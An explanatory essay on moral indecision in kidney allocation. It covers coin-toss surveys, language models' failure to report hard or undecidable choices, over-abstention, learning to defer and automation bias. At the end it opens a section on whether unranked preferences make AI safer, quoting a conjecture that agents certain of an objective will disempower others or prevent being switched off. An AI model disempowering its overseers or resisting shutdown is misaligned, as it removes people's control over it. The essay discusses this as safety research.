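When a program asks a person to settle a moral choice, the person may not be able to decide either. Surveys usually don't record this indecision because they make people pick one of two options. For *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues wrote 15 questions about who should receive a single kidney, each describing two patients by age, alcohol consumption and number of dependents. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient. Another group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin", and did so in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%.

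### What a coin toss means

People who had to choose between two patients gave 83% of their votes to the more popular one. Another group could also choose to toss a coin. In that group, the more popular patient's share was 77% if each coin toss counted as half a vote for each patient, and 89% if coin tosses were left out. Both shares differ from 83% by more than chance would explain. Splitting the tosses evenly would be right if people tossed a coin only when they thought the patients equal, but the groups agree only if about 71% of the tosses go to the more popular patient. So if the two groups held similar views, many people who would rather toss a coin do lean one way.

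McElfresh and colleagues describe a pair of patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who must choose between them overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most people who are allowed to toss a coin do so. Presumably they notice the difference but do not think it should decide who lives.

The researchers turned five explanations of indecision into formulas. Each formula gives one score to choosing patient i over patient j and another to tossing the coin. In the table below, u(i) is how strong the person considers patient i's claim, calculated as a weighted sum of the three features, and λ is a threshold that varies from person to person. The researchers convert scores into probabilities as in Drago and colleagues' model, so a higher score makes an answer more likely but not certain.

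To test the formulas, the team asked a larger sample to make 40 comparisons between randomly generated patients. Of the 132 people who had the option to toss a coin and passed the attention checks, 106 tossed it at least once. The last column shows the number of those 106 people for whom each formula fitted best.

| Formula | When the person tosses a coin | Score for choosing i | Score for the coin | Best fit for |
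|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | The two claims are close | u(i) − u(j) | λ | 29 (27%) |
| Max-δ | The two claims are far apart | u(i) − u(j) | twice the gap between the claims, minus λ | 11 (10%) |
| Min-U | Both claims are weak | u(i) | λ | 8 (8%) |
| Max-U | Both claims are strong | u(i) | twice the weaker claim, minus λ | 22 (21%) |
| Dom | Neither patient is ahead on every feature | i's lead on the feature where i does worst against j | λ | 0 |

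A small neural network fitted another 30 people best, a standard choice model fitted five best, and random answering fitted one best. The network's success is doubtful because, for the typical participant, it gave the 20 answers held back for testing less probability than guessing would, so it had probably memorised the 20 it was trained on. Min-δ and Max-U did better on the held-back answers, giving the actual answer a probability of about 43%, against 33% for guessing. According to the paper's text, the ranking used the training answers, but according to the table's caption, it used the held-back ones.

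No single formula performed best, so people apparently toss coins for different reasons. Max-δ's success is odd because it predicts that people will toss a coin when one patient's claim is much stronger, and McElfresh and colleagues also found it surprising. The paper also mentions that people toss coins because they would rather not play God and want somebody else to take responsibility, but none of the formulas represents this motive.

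The failure of Dom is weak evidence against the idea that people find some patients incomparable, because Dom is a crude version of that idea. It is the only one of the five formulas in which conflict between features causes the indecision. The other four give every patient a single number, so the person ranks every pair and sometimes tosses a coin anyway. With three independent features, one patient is ahead on all of them in only about a quarter of random pairs, so a strict version of Dom would predict coin tosses in the other three quarters. (A negative λ softens this by ignoring small deficits.) Someone who regards a range of weights as permissible would toss a coin much less often, but the study had no formula for such a person.

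### Answers that change between sessions

People who have to choose may also choose differently on another day. In 2024, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, a team that included four of the same researchers, put the same kidney questions to people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, they analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared every time. Three of the six were designed to be easy and three to divide opinion. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features to make repeated pairs harder to recognise.

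On the divisive pairs, people departed from their own more frequent answer between 10% and 18% of the time on average, though this varied widely between individuals. Someone who answered by tossing a fair coin in all ten sessions would depart from their more frequent answer about 38% of the time, so these answers were unstable but far from random. Slips of the mouse probably don't explain the changes, because in the second study a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials on the repeated pairs. Answers were less stable when people took longer to respond, and this link was clearest for comparisons that people found difficult.

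None of these studies let people decide by tossing a coin. The results therefore fit well with Benavoli and colleagues' explanation that someone who cannot rank two options may pick differently the next day, but they also fit well with a change of mind or a passing mood.

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about which features should matter, then asked each of them to decide three cases. Four changed an opinion during the conversation. One of them had said that a patient's working hours after a transplant should not matter, but then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six people expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some said they needed more information, which might change their answer.

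Several interviewees who were stuck based their choice on a single feature. Two of them did this in a case where one patient had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while the other had no dependents and would gain 20. The first interviewee went by years gained and chose the patient without dependents. The second thought that the pros and cons cancelled out, went by time on the waiting list, and chose the patient with a dependent. A survey would record these choices as firm, opposite preferences, even though both people had been stuck.

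Many interviewees said they were weighing features against each other. When the researchers asked for the weights, they could say which features counted for more but could not give precise numbers. Wang's imagined panel of experts was in the same position after it had finished thinking, whereas the interviewees may not have finished.

### Training on answers given once

Suppose a hospital surveys people once, on a divisive pair of patients, and each person has a 15% chance of giving their less usual answer. The survey then records the unusual answer for about 15% of them. If 70% of people usually favour one patient, the survey will find about 64% in favour on average. The majority survives, so a system that serves a whole population loses fairly little from this kind of noise. (Boerstler and colleagues did not measure whether the totals shifted between sessions.)

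The damage is greater for a system meant to represent one person, such as a doctor's assistant trained on the doctor's past choices, because it would treat an answer from one day as the doctor's settled view. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and found that models of the same person from different sessions made significantly different predictions. The errors are worst in difficult cases, where the hospital most needs to know what the doctor thinks.

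Repeating the hard questions would help. If the doctor chooses Ana on Monday and Ben on Thursday, the program could store the pair as unsettled and ask about it. This takes more of the doctor's time, and the options in an unsettled pair may still be comparable.

One interviewee liked the idea of following a computer so as to "not have to feel regret or guilt about it". People who can't decide may be tempted to hand the choice to a machine, which is a problem if the machine is designed to defer such choices to them.

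### Do language models toss the coin?

John Dickerson, who co-wrote *Indecision Modeling*, later worked with a different team to put the same kind of kidney question to language models. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The team ran a set of 14 comparisons from McElfresh and colleagues 60 times on each model.

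First, the models had to choose a patient. Across the comparisons, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of answers from the models whose figures the paper reports. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models' answers obscure the disagreement found among people. That matters if a hospital repeatedly asks one model the same question. But 60 runs of one model are more like one person answering 60 times than 60 people answering once, so the low figures don't show that the models failed to detect a hard choice.

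The coin is a fairer test, because each person who tossed it did so individually. When the researchers added "Flip a coin" to the list of answers, the models chose it in very few cases and significantly less often than people did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most, though still far less than people. The researchers then replaced the coin with other wordings, in case the models had some objection to chance:

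- "Both patients deserve the kidney"
- "Neither patient deserves the kidney"
- "Both patients are too similar"
- "I need more information"

The wording made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare whichever answer was on offer.

Making the models pick their words more randomly did not produce meaningful indecision either. With randomness set very high, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always tossed the coin, but much of their output was gibberish, and the researchers had to keep sampling until they got a clear answer.

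A model that gives a definite answer may still change it when the options are reordered. Describing Patient B before Patient A changed which patient Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred in 36% of the comparisons, or five of the 14. The figure was 21% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 7% for GPT-4o and zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reversals occurred only when the patients differed in their number of dependents. A hospital could check for this by asking every question twice, with the patients swapped, and treating a changed answer as no answer.

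### Teaching a model to be indecisive

Dickerson and colleagues also tried to train four smaller open models, the largest being Gemma 3 27B, to express indecision. They used low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They trained the models on 3,960 answers from the larger kidney survey, 30 from each of 132 people, and tested whether the models could predict each person's remaining ten answers.

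None of the four models tossed the coin before training, but afterwards they did so in a substantial share of answers. The best model, Qwen3 14B, correctly predicted 45% of people's answers before training and 66% after, about the same as a small neural network trained on the survey alone.

However, more than 60% of the models' coin tosses were on comparisons where the person had chosen a patient, and the models failed to toss a coin in more than 75% of the comparisons where the person had tossed one. In the earlier pilot, people tossed the coin about 30% of the time. If the rate was similar here, about 30% of the coin tosses made by a program tossing at random would have matched a person's, so the trained models may have done only a little better than chance.

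Dickerson and colleagues read this as poor calibration, but part of the mismatch comes from the test. Each prompt described the two patients but not the person answering. Some people in the survey never tossed a coin and others often did, so even a perfect model of the population would often be wrong about individuals. A better test would compare how often the model and the population toss a coin for each kind of pair.

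Showing models a person's earlier answers did not solve the problem. In another experiment, the researchers gave larger models 20 of one person's answers and asked them to predict the next 20. With the coin available, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 48% to 44%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 47% to 54%. A simple decision tree fitted to the same 20 answers reached 71%. Twenty answers are therefore enough to reveal a pattern in people's choices, but the language models did not pick it up from the prompt.

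### Hidden rules for breaking deadlocks

A kidney question has no answer key, so nobody can mark a model wrong for choosing Ana. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, August 2026) reports tests of GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B on formal puzzles about preferences, which can be marked because logic alone shows whether an answer exists.

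In one task, four models compared bundles of items, given a person's ranking of the individual items. If she ranks pizza first, then sushi, curry and soup, her ranking does not determine whether she prefers pizza with soup or sushi with curry, because the first bundle has both the best dish and the worst. The models nearly always answered anyway, by favouring the bundle with the highest-ranked item. When the full ranking covered 50 items, they correctly said that they could not decide in at most 20% of cases, depending on the model and the type of ranking. They were close to perfect when one bundle was better item by item. All four kept to their rule even when it favoured one well-liked item over a bundle of 20 others.

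This rule is a defensible way to complete the ordering, but the person never stated it. Hosseini and colleagues checked how often the models described it as an assumption. Counting those answers as correct raised the best score on one set of comparisons only from 17% to 23%. The two interviewees who let a single feature decide used a similar shortcut for kidneys, but they told the interviewer they were doing so.

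Rewriting the puzzle as a story about a person choosing a meal made no real difference. Letting the models write and run programs didn't help either: the programs contained the same assumption, and every answer to an undecidable bundle question was wrong. A calculation attached to a recommendation therefore doesn't guarantee that the ranking came from a hospital's own values.

### When an "uncertain" option helps

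Another task gave the models a list of statements such as "a is preferred to b" and "b is preferred to c", then asked about two items. The items are ranked only if a chain of statements connects them. The researchers asked some questions in open-ended form and others as multiple choice, with "there is not enough information to decide" among the options. The table shows the share of correct answers for 100 items and 150 statements, where the connecting chains were long.

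| Model | No answer follows, open question | No answer follows, with the option | An answer follows, open question | An answer follows, with the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

The option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and had no downside. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped inventing answers but began to decline two thirds of the questions it had previously answered correctly. GPT-5.2's results are excellent in the first two columns and poor in the last two. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the model stopped searching too early and declared items incomparable when a chain existed.

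So a model that always abstains can get full marks on a test that contains only unanswerable questions. The same thing happened when the models had to pair up two groups so that no two people who weren't paired together would be at least as happy with each other as with their assigned partners. Some sets of preferences make this impossible. When allowed to return an empty answer, GPT-5.2 did so in 97% of the larger impossible cases and 93% of the larger possible ones.

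The open questions also show how the models arrived at invented answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked two items that no chain connected, it usually did so by comparing how many other items each one beat or lost to. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did the same and sometimes assumed that the question contained a typo. In 40% of its mistaken answers, Gemini acknowledged that no chain existed but chose an item anyway.

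These puzzles are not about ethics, and a model could behave differently when lives are at stake. But they show that a model can fail to report that a ranking is missing, even when simple logic is enough to show it.

Training models to reason at length does not seem to solve this problem. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including some with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even on the kinds of mathematics and science questions it covers. A carefully written instruction helped models abstain but did not eliminate the problem. One plausible cause is that this training uses only problems that have answers and rewards correct final answers, so models are not rewarded for recognizing when a problem has no answer.

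All the models in these studies had successors by October 2026. The newest, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were tested only on the formal puzzles. The nine models that answered the kidney questions are older.

### What developers ask for

Developers do not want their models to settle every moral dispute. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to approach moral questions with the humility it would bring to open empirical ones, and to spread its confidence over several ethical views instead of adopting one framework. On divisive political and social topics, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information and, by default, not to volunteer its own opinion. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to describe the significant views on a contested question fairly and not to steer the user towards one, except on questions that touch on basic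 human rights, which they should answer plainly.

Both companies mainly ask their models to withhold their views. Claude may decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one, so its silence on a contested question does not mean that it has no ranking. A hospital that received a balanced summary of the arguments for Ana and Ben could not tell whether the model had a preference.

The kidney experiments are a poor test of these instructions. The prompts told each model to select an option and reply in a fixed format, so a model that would have explained both sides in an ordinary conversation might have picked a patient. Claude 3.5 Haiku also predates the 2026 constitution. The results are more relevant to software that calls a model automatically and accepts only a short answer.

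### What a choice cannot show

People may choose a coin toss for almost any reason that they haven't ranked two patients. They may think the patients are equal, lack a fact about them, be unable to weigh age against dependents, or not want the responsibility. Dickerson and colleagues offered differently worded answers to try to separate some of these reasons, but an answer such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" suits both someone who thinks the patients are equal and someone who cannot compare them.

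The small-improvement test seems the obvious remedy, but none of these studies ran it on purpose. It could also mislead, as the patients who differ by one drink a week show. If both had four drinks a week, they would be identical and therefore equal. Most people would consider it an improvement if one patient cut down to three, yet most still toss the coin. Taken at face value, the test would imply that the two identical patients had not been equal. The mistake is to assume that people who toss a coin think neither patient is better, when they may think one has a slightly stronger claim. A survey would do better to ask separately whether either patient has the stronger claim and how the hospital should choose between them.

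A language model that calls a case difficult may only be repeating what people write about such cases, because its training text is full of people agonising over hard choices. The fine-tuned models give reason for this concern, since they learned that people sometimes toss coins but learned little about when people do so.

Varying the case would provide better evidence. A model that reports a hard choice between Ana and Ben should stop doing so if the case is changed so that Ben would gain more years as well as having waited longer. It should still report a hard choice if Ana would gain an extra six months, and its report should stay the same if the patients swap places. Passing these tests would not show whether the model has conflicting values or has copied the pattern from people who do. A hospital could still rely on the reports if the pattern held in cases unlike those the model had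 seen.

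## When should the machine hand the decision to a person?

Even if the program's report that Ana and Ben are a hard choice is reliable, the hospital still has one kidney for two patients. The program then has five options.

- It can refer the case to the transplant committee. This makes sense if the committee can answer in time and has something the program lacks, such as more facts or the authority to decide.
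- It can show the surviving options with the reasons for each, for example "Ana if a year of waiting counts for less than 1.5 years of life gained, Ben if it counts for more". This suits cases that a person was going to decide anyway.
- It can pick at random. A lottery is quick and gives both patients the same chance, which is defensible if both are acceptable recipients and nobody could learn more before the kidney spoils. It is a poor response to a missing blood test.
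- It can follow a fixed default, such as "longest wait first". People can inspect a default in advance and check that the program obeyed it, but it needs a stronger defence than a lottery because the same kind of patient loses every time.
- It can search for a better option, such as a second compatible kidney at another hospital. This is worth trying whenever waiting is cheap.

### When is a referral worth its cost?

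Engineers usually decide whether to refer by comparing costs. The program should refer a case when

expected loss from acting > cost of referral + expected loss from human error.

Suppose the program's best option has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a wrong choice loses 10 points. Acting then loses 3 points on average. Referring the decision to a reviewer takes time worth 1 point. If the reviewer errs 15% of the time, referring loses 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 points on average, so the program should refer. If the reviewer is overloaded and errs 30% of the time, referring loses 1 + 3 = 4 points, so the program should act. The expected losses are equal when the reviewer errs 20% of the time. Between 20% and 30%, the reviewer is more accurate than the program, but not by enough to make up for the time the referral takes.

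The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed when a pattern-recognition classifier should refuse to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states his rule for a question with two possible answers. A mistake counts as a loss of 1, a refusal counts as a loss of c, and p is the probability that the first answer is correct. The program gives the first answer if p is above 1 − c, gives the second if p is below c, and refuses in between. It only needs to determine which of these three ranges p falls in, not the exact value of p.

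The hospital's numbers fit this rule once divided by 10. With the rested reviewer, c is 0.25, so the program acts only if it is more than 75% sure of its best option. It is 70% sure, so it refers the decision to the reviewer. With the overloaded reviewer, c is 0.4, the threshold falls to 60%, and the program acts. If c reached 0.5, the program would never refer a decision, because even a guess between two answers is right half the time.

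Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, warns that the rule is not appropriate when a program has only estimated its confidence from data. A program whose confidence is 80% but which is right 70% of the time will act on cases it should refer to the rested reviewer.

Eckersley suggested a similar rule, in which the machine asks a person when no option leads by a set margin. With two options, a lead of 0.5 means credences of 0.75 and 0.25, so requiring that lead gives the same decisions as Chow's rule with c at 0.25. The rules diverge when the stakes vary, because a fixed margin ignores how bad a mistake would be. If a mistake lost 100 points, referring the case to the rested reviewer would lose 1 + 15 = 16 points on average, so the program should act only when it is more than 84% sure. If a mistake lost 2 points, referring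 would lose 1.3 on average, more than the 1 point lost by a pure guess, so the program should never refer.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same loss, c, to every refusal, but a reviewer may be better at some cases than others. Suppose the committee errs 10% of the time on questions about a patient's home life and 35% of the time on questions about laboratory results, while the program errs 30% of the time on both. If a mistake counts as a loss of 10 and each referral adds 1, the expected loss from referring is 2 for home-life questions and 4.5 for laboratory questions. The expected loss from acting is 3 for both, so the program should refer only the questions about home life.

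In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) trained programs to decide when to hand a case to a decision-maker, an approach called learning to defer. At each rate of deferral, these programs classified more cases correctly than programs that learned only when to refuse, because they adapted to the decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses. The best of them also did better than either the decision-maker or an ordinary classifier working alone.

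Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a system to defer, using samples of an expert's decisions. One part of the system learns to answer and another learns when to pass the case on. The main obstacle is that the true loss, the penalty that training tries to minimize, jumps when the system switches from answering to deferring, so it has no useful gradient for training. They replace it with a smooth loss that, given enough data and a flexible enough model, leads to the same decisions as minimizing the true loss.

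Later work also penalizes use of the expert's time. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) treats "defer" as one more possible answer, with a fixed penalty of β plus a penalty of α if the expert is wrong. Setting α to 10 and β to 1 gives the right-hand side of the hospital's rule.

### When neither choice is a mistake

All of these methods assume that each case has a correct answer, because otherwise neither the program nor the reviewer would have an error rate. Wang's panel of experts, who accept any exchange rate k from 1 to 2 between waiting time and years gained, would not consider it a mistake to give the kidney to either Ana or Ben. The expected loss from acting is then zero, while a referral still has a loss of 1, so a program that applied the rule literally would never refer a truly hard choice.

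The same scores have different implications for a designer who believes that one value of k is correct but doesn't know which. Choosing Ana loses two points if k is 2, because she scores 19 and Ben scores 21, and choosing Ben loses two points if k is 1. Referring the decision to the committee might be worthwhile if its members knew more about k than was built into the program.

Training data can hide this problem, because a program trained on past decisions treats each one as correct. Suppose the committee settled its hard cases by tossing a coin. Both the program and an independent reviewer would appear to err half the time on such pairs, because nobody can predict a coin toss. The expected penalty would be 5 for acting and 6 for referring, so the program would act. But if the hospital sent referrals to the same committee and scored reviewers against that committee's decisions, the committee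 would be right by definition, and the program would refer every case on which it was less than 90% sure. In both versions, the decision to refer depends on how the labels were collected and has little to do with Ana and Ben.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two situations that a cost rule treats as the same. Under normative uncertainty, the system still has something to learn about how it should behave. Under normative indeterminacy, no standard or consensus exists yet, so the system's specification is incomplete. They want developers to settle the second kind of case with the people affected, and to treat dissent as a sign that the specification needs changing. If they are right, a duty doctor answering a referral at three in the morning is the wrong person to decide how much waiting should count, because the doctor's decision would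 settle only that case and leave the system without a standard for the next kidney.

### May a machine settle a hard choice?

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognise when options are on a par, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. In such a case, a machine "should halt its processing and await human input" (quoted by Wang). Chang does not want to restrict machines to giving advice. She notes that algorithms already decide what news people read and whether they qualify for a mortgage, and she expects more of this.

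The main alternative to waiting is a coin toss. Chang argues that when options are on a par, a coin toss is never "intrinsically permissible", meaning permissible because of how the options relate to each other. She allows one when the chooser faces uncertainty, when the options are incomparable, or when a vague concept leaves the matter open.

Ruth Chang would leave hard choices to people because people can commit to an option. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a talk from February 2025 in which Chang said that a person facing a hard choice can either commit or drift. Someone who commits to a partner makes him the best person for her to spend her life with, which she doesn't do if she merely drifts into choosing him. A machine might predict what she would commit to, but a prediction doesn't create the reason that her commitment would have created. In Cherwell's *Ruth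 Chang*, an interview from February 2026, Chang compares machines that rank everything to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career and spouse, because the child hasn't made those choices even if none of them is bad.

Her argument seems too generous in permitting a coin toss under uncertainty. If Ana has the better claim with probability 0.7, a coin toss picks the wrong patient half the time, whereas choosing Ana would be wrong 30% of the time. Her distinction between incomparable options and options on a par is also hard to apply, since a program's choices alone would not reveal which kind it faced. And the word "intrinsically" leaves an exception, because she counts saving time as an extrinsic ground for a choice, and a hospital with an hour left to use a kidney has such a ground.

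The meaning of commitment is also less clear when other people bear the result. A person who commits to a career changes her own life, but if a committee commits to prioritizing years gained, Ben goes without. A lottery at least gives him the same chance as Ana.

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, builds on Chang's theory to conclude that AI cannot and should not resolve hard choices. His example is a hiring program that is supposed to treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and he cites a proof that three of the basic conditions generally conflict. As an invented illustration, suppose 60% of one group of applicants and 30% of another would do the job well, and the program can tell applicants apart only by group. Scores of 60 and 30 are accurate for each group as a whole, but a good candidate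 from the second group gets half the score of a good candidate from the first. Goodman argues that the competing definitions are on a par, so people have to commit to one before anyone can build it into a program.

An employer could have good reasons to prefer one of the definitions for a particular job, so the conflict between them does not prove that they are on a par. Goodman argues that AI cannot resolve such choices because machine learning needs a single number to optimise. A system that keeps several weightings avoids part of this problem, because it can at least detect the conflict. He also argues that AI should not resolve them, because only a moral agent can take responsibility for what matters. Giving the system more kinds of output would not answer this second objection.

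Wang disagrees with both of them about how often a person has to step in. He thinks tossing a coin is entirely appropriate for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but not for Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Referral also fails when choices are fast or frequent. A self-driving car might face many hard choices on a single trip, and handing each of them to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and could cause a crash. Random picking is faster, uses fewer resources and may be fairer. But it breaks the link between the machine's internal states and its actions, so it would be hard to hold the machine accountable for those choices if anyone ever wanted to.

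The remaining possibility is that the machine resolves the choice itself. For Wang, this means starting without a preference and forming one by deliberating, as a person does when she reconsiders what she cares about. He argues that no known system can do this the way people can, because even programs that modify their own reward do so within a framework that people designed. A machine that could revise its own objectives might move them away from ours, and its decisions would be harder to explain. Limited revision might be enough for hard choices, but he doubts that the limit would be easy to draw. He leaves open whether the benefits could ever justify the risk.

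Laitinen and Sahlgren agree that robots cannot create reasons by committing themselves, and they doubt that designers or users are well placed to make those commitments for a robot that works autonomously, especially when nobody foresaw the choice. For choices that recur, Goodman's example suggests a way round Wang's objection about speed, because people settle the definition of fairness once and the program then applies it to every applicant. A regulator could likewise settle in advance how cars should share out risk between passengers and pedestrians. This counts as a human decision only if somebody makes it and defends it. Engineers who adjust the weights until the test drives look good have drifted, in Chang's sense.

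### What reviewers do with referred cases

To apply its rule, the hospital needs to know the reviewer's error rate, whoever the reviewer is. Designers have usually taken this rate from old records, which show how people decided when no machine was involved. But two experiments found that people decide differently when they know a machine has deferred to them.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Their system kept the images it was confident about and deferred the rest. They showed 198 people 80 of the deferred images and asked whether each contained an animal. Each person saw 20 images with no message, 20 with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both.

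People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with the notice alone. Bondi and colleagues think the notice led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, though they did not test this. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. When people saw only the prediction, their accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points on images where the AI was right and fell by 8.7 on images where it was wrong.

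The experimenters chose images so that the AI was right on exactly half. If the gains from showing correct predictions and the losses from showing wrong ones stayed the same, showing the prediction would help only if the AI was right on more than about 63% of the cases it deferred. It was right on 57.7% of the full set of deferred images. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the pattern to hold for every task or level of expertise, but a hospital has some reason to hide its program's tentative choice of patient, at least until the committee has formed a view.

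A newer study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gives a less encouraging result. The researchers gave 259 clinicians nine cases each of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease could be the cause, and each has its own treatment. The clinicians handled three cases unaided. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of an AI's predictions and 134 to see a version that withheld its wrong predictions and showed "the model defers to you" instead. To imitate an imperfect system, they also withheld some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those withheld. The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

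| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The second row shows automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when it is wrong. Deferring removed the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the overall fall from 62% to 55% was not. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment for these patients. Every clinician did the unaided cases first, so fatigue or practice could explain part of the difference from that baseline.

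After the three unaided cases, the clinicians in the deferral group had to confirm that the AI could defer whether or not it had predicted the condition. They may still have taken a deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition. Jabbour and colleagues offer another explanation, that the conditions the AI did comment on came to mind more easily. Compared with the unaided cases, the share of treatments missed rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had not used such tools in practice and by 2 points among the 78 who had. The study was not designed to compare these groups, which also differed in age, sex and profession.

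Partial orders could cause the same problem because they also produce an incomplete display. A program that reports "Ana ahead of Cal" and omits Ben could make Ben look weaker than he is. Stating explicitly that Ben is not ranked against either of them might help, but the clinicians' experience with an explicit notice suggests that it would not be enough.

A moderate change in the reviewer's behaviour can reverse the referral decision. Suppose a hospital's records show a reviewer error rate of 15%, and the deferral notice raises it to 22%, the same seven-point increase as in the clinicians' overall error rate. Referring then has an expected loss of 1 + 2.2 = 3.2, and the program should have acted. A hospital should therefore measure its reviewers' errors with the notice in place.

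### How many cases can people review?

The reviewer's error rate can also depend on how many cases the program refers. Suppose 40 cases arrive in a day, and each error adds 10 to the loss and each referral adds 1. The program errs on 30% of cases, while the only reviewer errs on 15% when handling 20 cases and 30% when handling 40. The expected loss is 120 if the program acts on every case, 160 if it refers every case, and 50 + 60 = 110 if it refers 20 and acts on 20. A rule that considers each case separately, using the reviewer's 15% error rate, would refer all 40 and produce the largest loss of the three.

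A designer can prevent this by limiting the share of cases that the program refers to a person. Bondi and colleagues set their system to defer 1% of images. For a camera project that collects about 109,000 images a month, they estimate at most 3 hours of human work instead of 302. The larger figure allows ten seconds for every image. At the one second they allow for an easy image, the full job would still take about 33 hours.

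Wildlife images suit this approach because most are easy and the hard ones can wait. A moral system that leaves many pairs of actions unranked might have to refer far more than 1% of its cases to a person. Neither experiment tested that situation, since participants in both answered a fixed set of online questions that had correct answers.

### Waiting is also a choice

The rule should account for the harm done by waiting for a referral. In the first example, referring to the rested reviewer is half a point better than acting. If each hour of delay damages the kidney by a quarter of a point, a two-hour wait cancels that advantage. Before referring a case, the program therefore needs to estimate how long the committee will take.

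Once the program has asked for a decision, it should ignore the hours already lost, because acting won't recover them. It should compare the likely harm from acting now with the likely harm from the remaining wait. But if the committee always seems to be ten minutes from answering, waiting a little longer always looks worthwhile, and the kidney spoils. A fixed deadline avoids this, provided somebody has decided what happens when it passes.

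Many systems do nothing when they get no answer, and their designers may not think of this as a decision. But doing nothing favours whoever benefits from the status quo. A patient who can't breathe gets no antibiotics. A social media post awaiting review stays up if the system publishes posts before reviewing them, and stays hidden if it reviews them first.

Language models may make this worse if hospitals use them to choose the default or advise the committee. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (PNAS, 2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. On the dilemmas that set a moral rule against a better overall outcome, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning that they more often favoured inaction over action. A second experiment with 474 people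 found the same bias, and also found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question so that "no" meant acting. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Comparing models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots suggested that this training was the likely cause.

A model's preference for inaction can reflect a respectable moral view, since many people believe that killing is worse than letting die. A tendency to answer "no" can't be defended this way, because rewording the question changes neither the action nor its consequences.

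A hospital can check for both problems by changing how it asks the model. It can ask each question in two forms, "Should we go ahead without the committee?" and "Should we hold the kidney for the committee?", and discard the advice if both answers are no. It can also list waiting as an option alongside Ana and Ben, and state the consequences of waiting. The kidney loses a quarter of a point an hour, and if nobody answers by six o'clock, it goes to the patient who has waited longest.

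## Does leaving some actions unranked make AI safer?

A hospital might leave Ana and Ben unranked because it doesn't know enough to justify ranking them. Some researchers claim a larger benefit, arguing that a machine with an uncertain objective, or with gaps in its preferences, would be less likely to overpower people or stop them from switching it off.

### Eckersley's two conjectures

Whatever a machine is built to achieve, other people may get in its way, so it may do better if it first removes their power to interfere. Writers on AI risk call such sub-goals instrumentally convergent, because very different objectives lead to them. Eckersley thinks the danger is closely connected to moral certainty, and he proposes two conjectures:

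- **Totalitarian convergence:** powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended objective will disable or disempower others in all or almost all cases.
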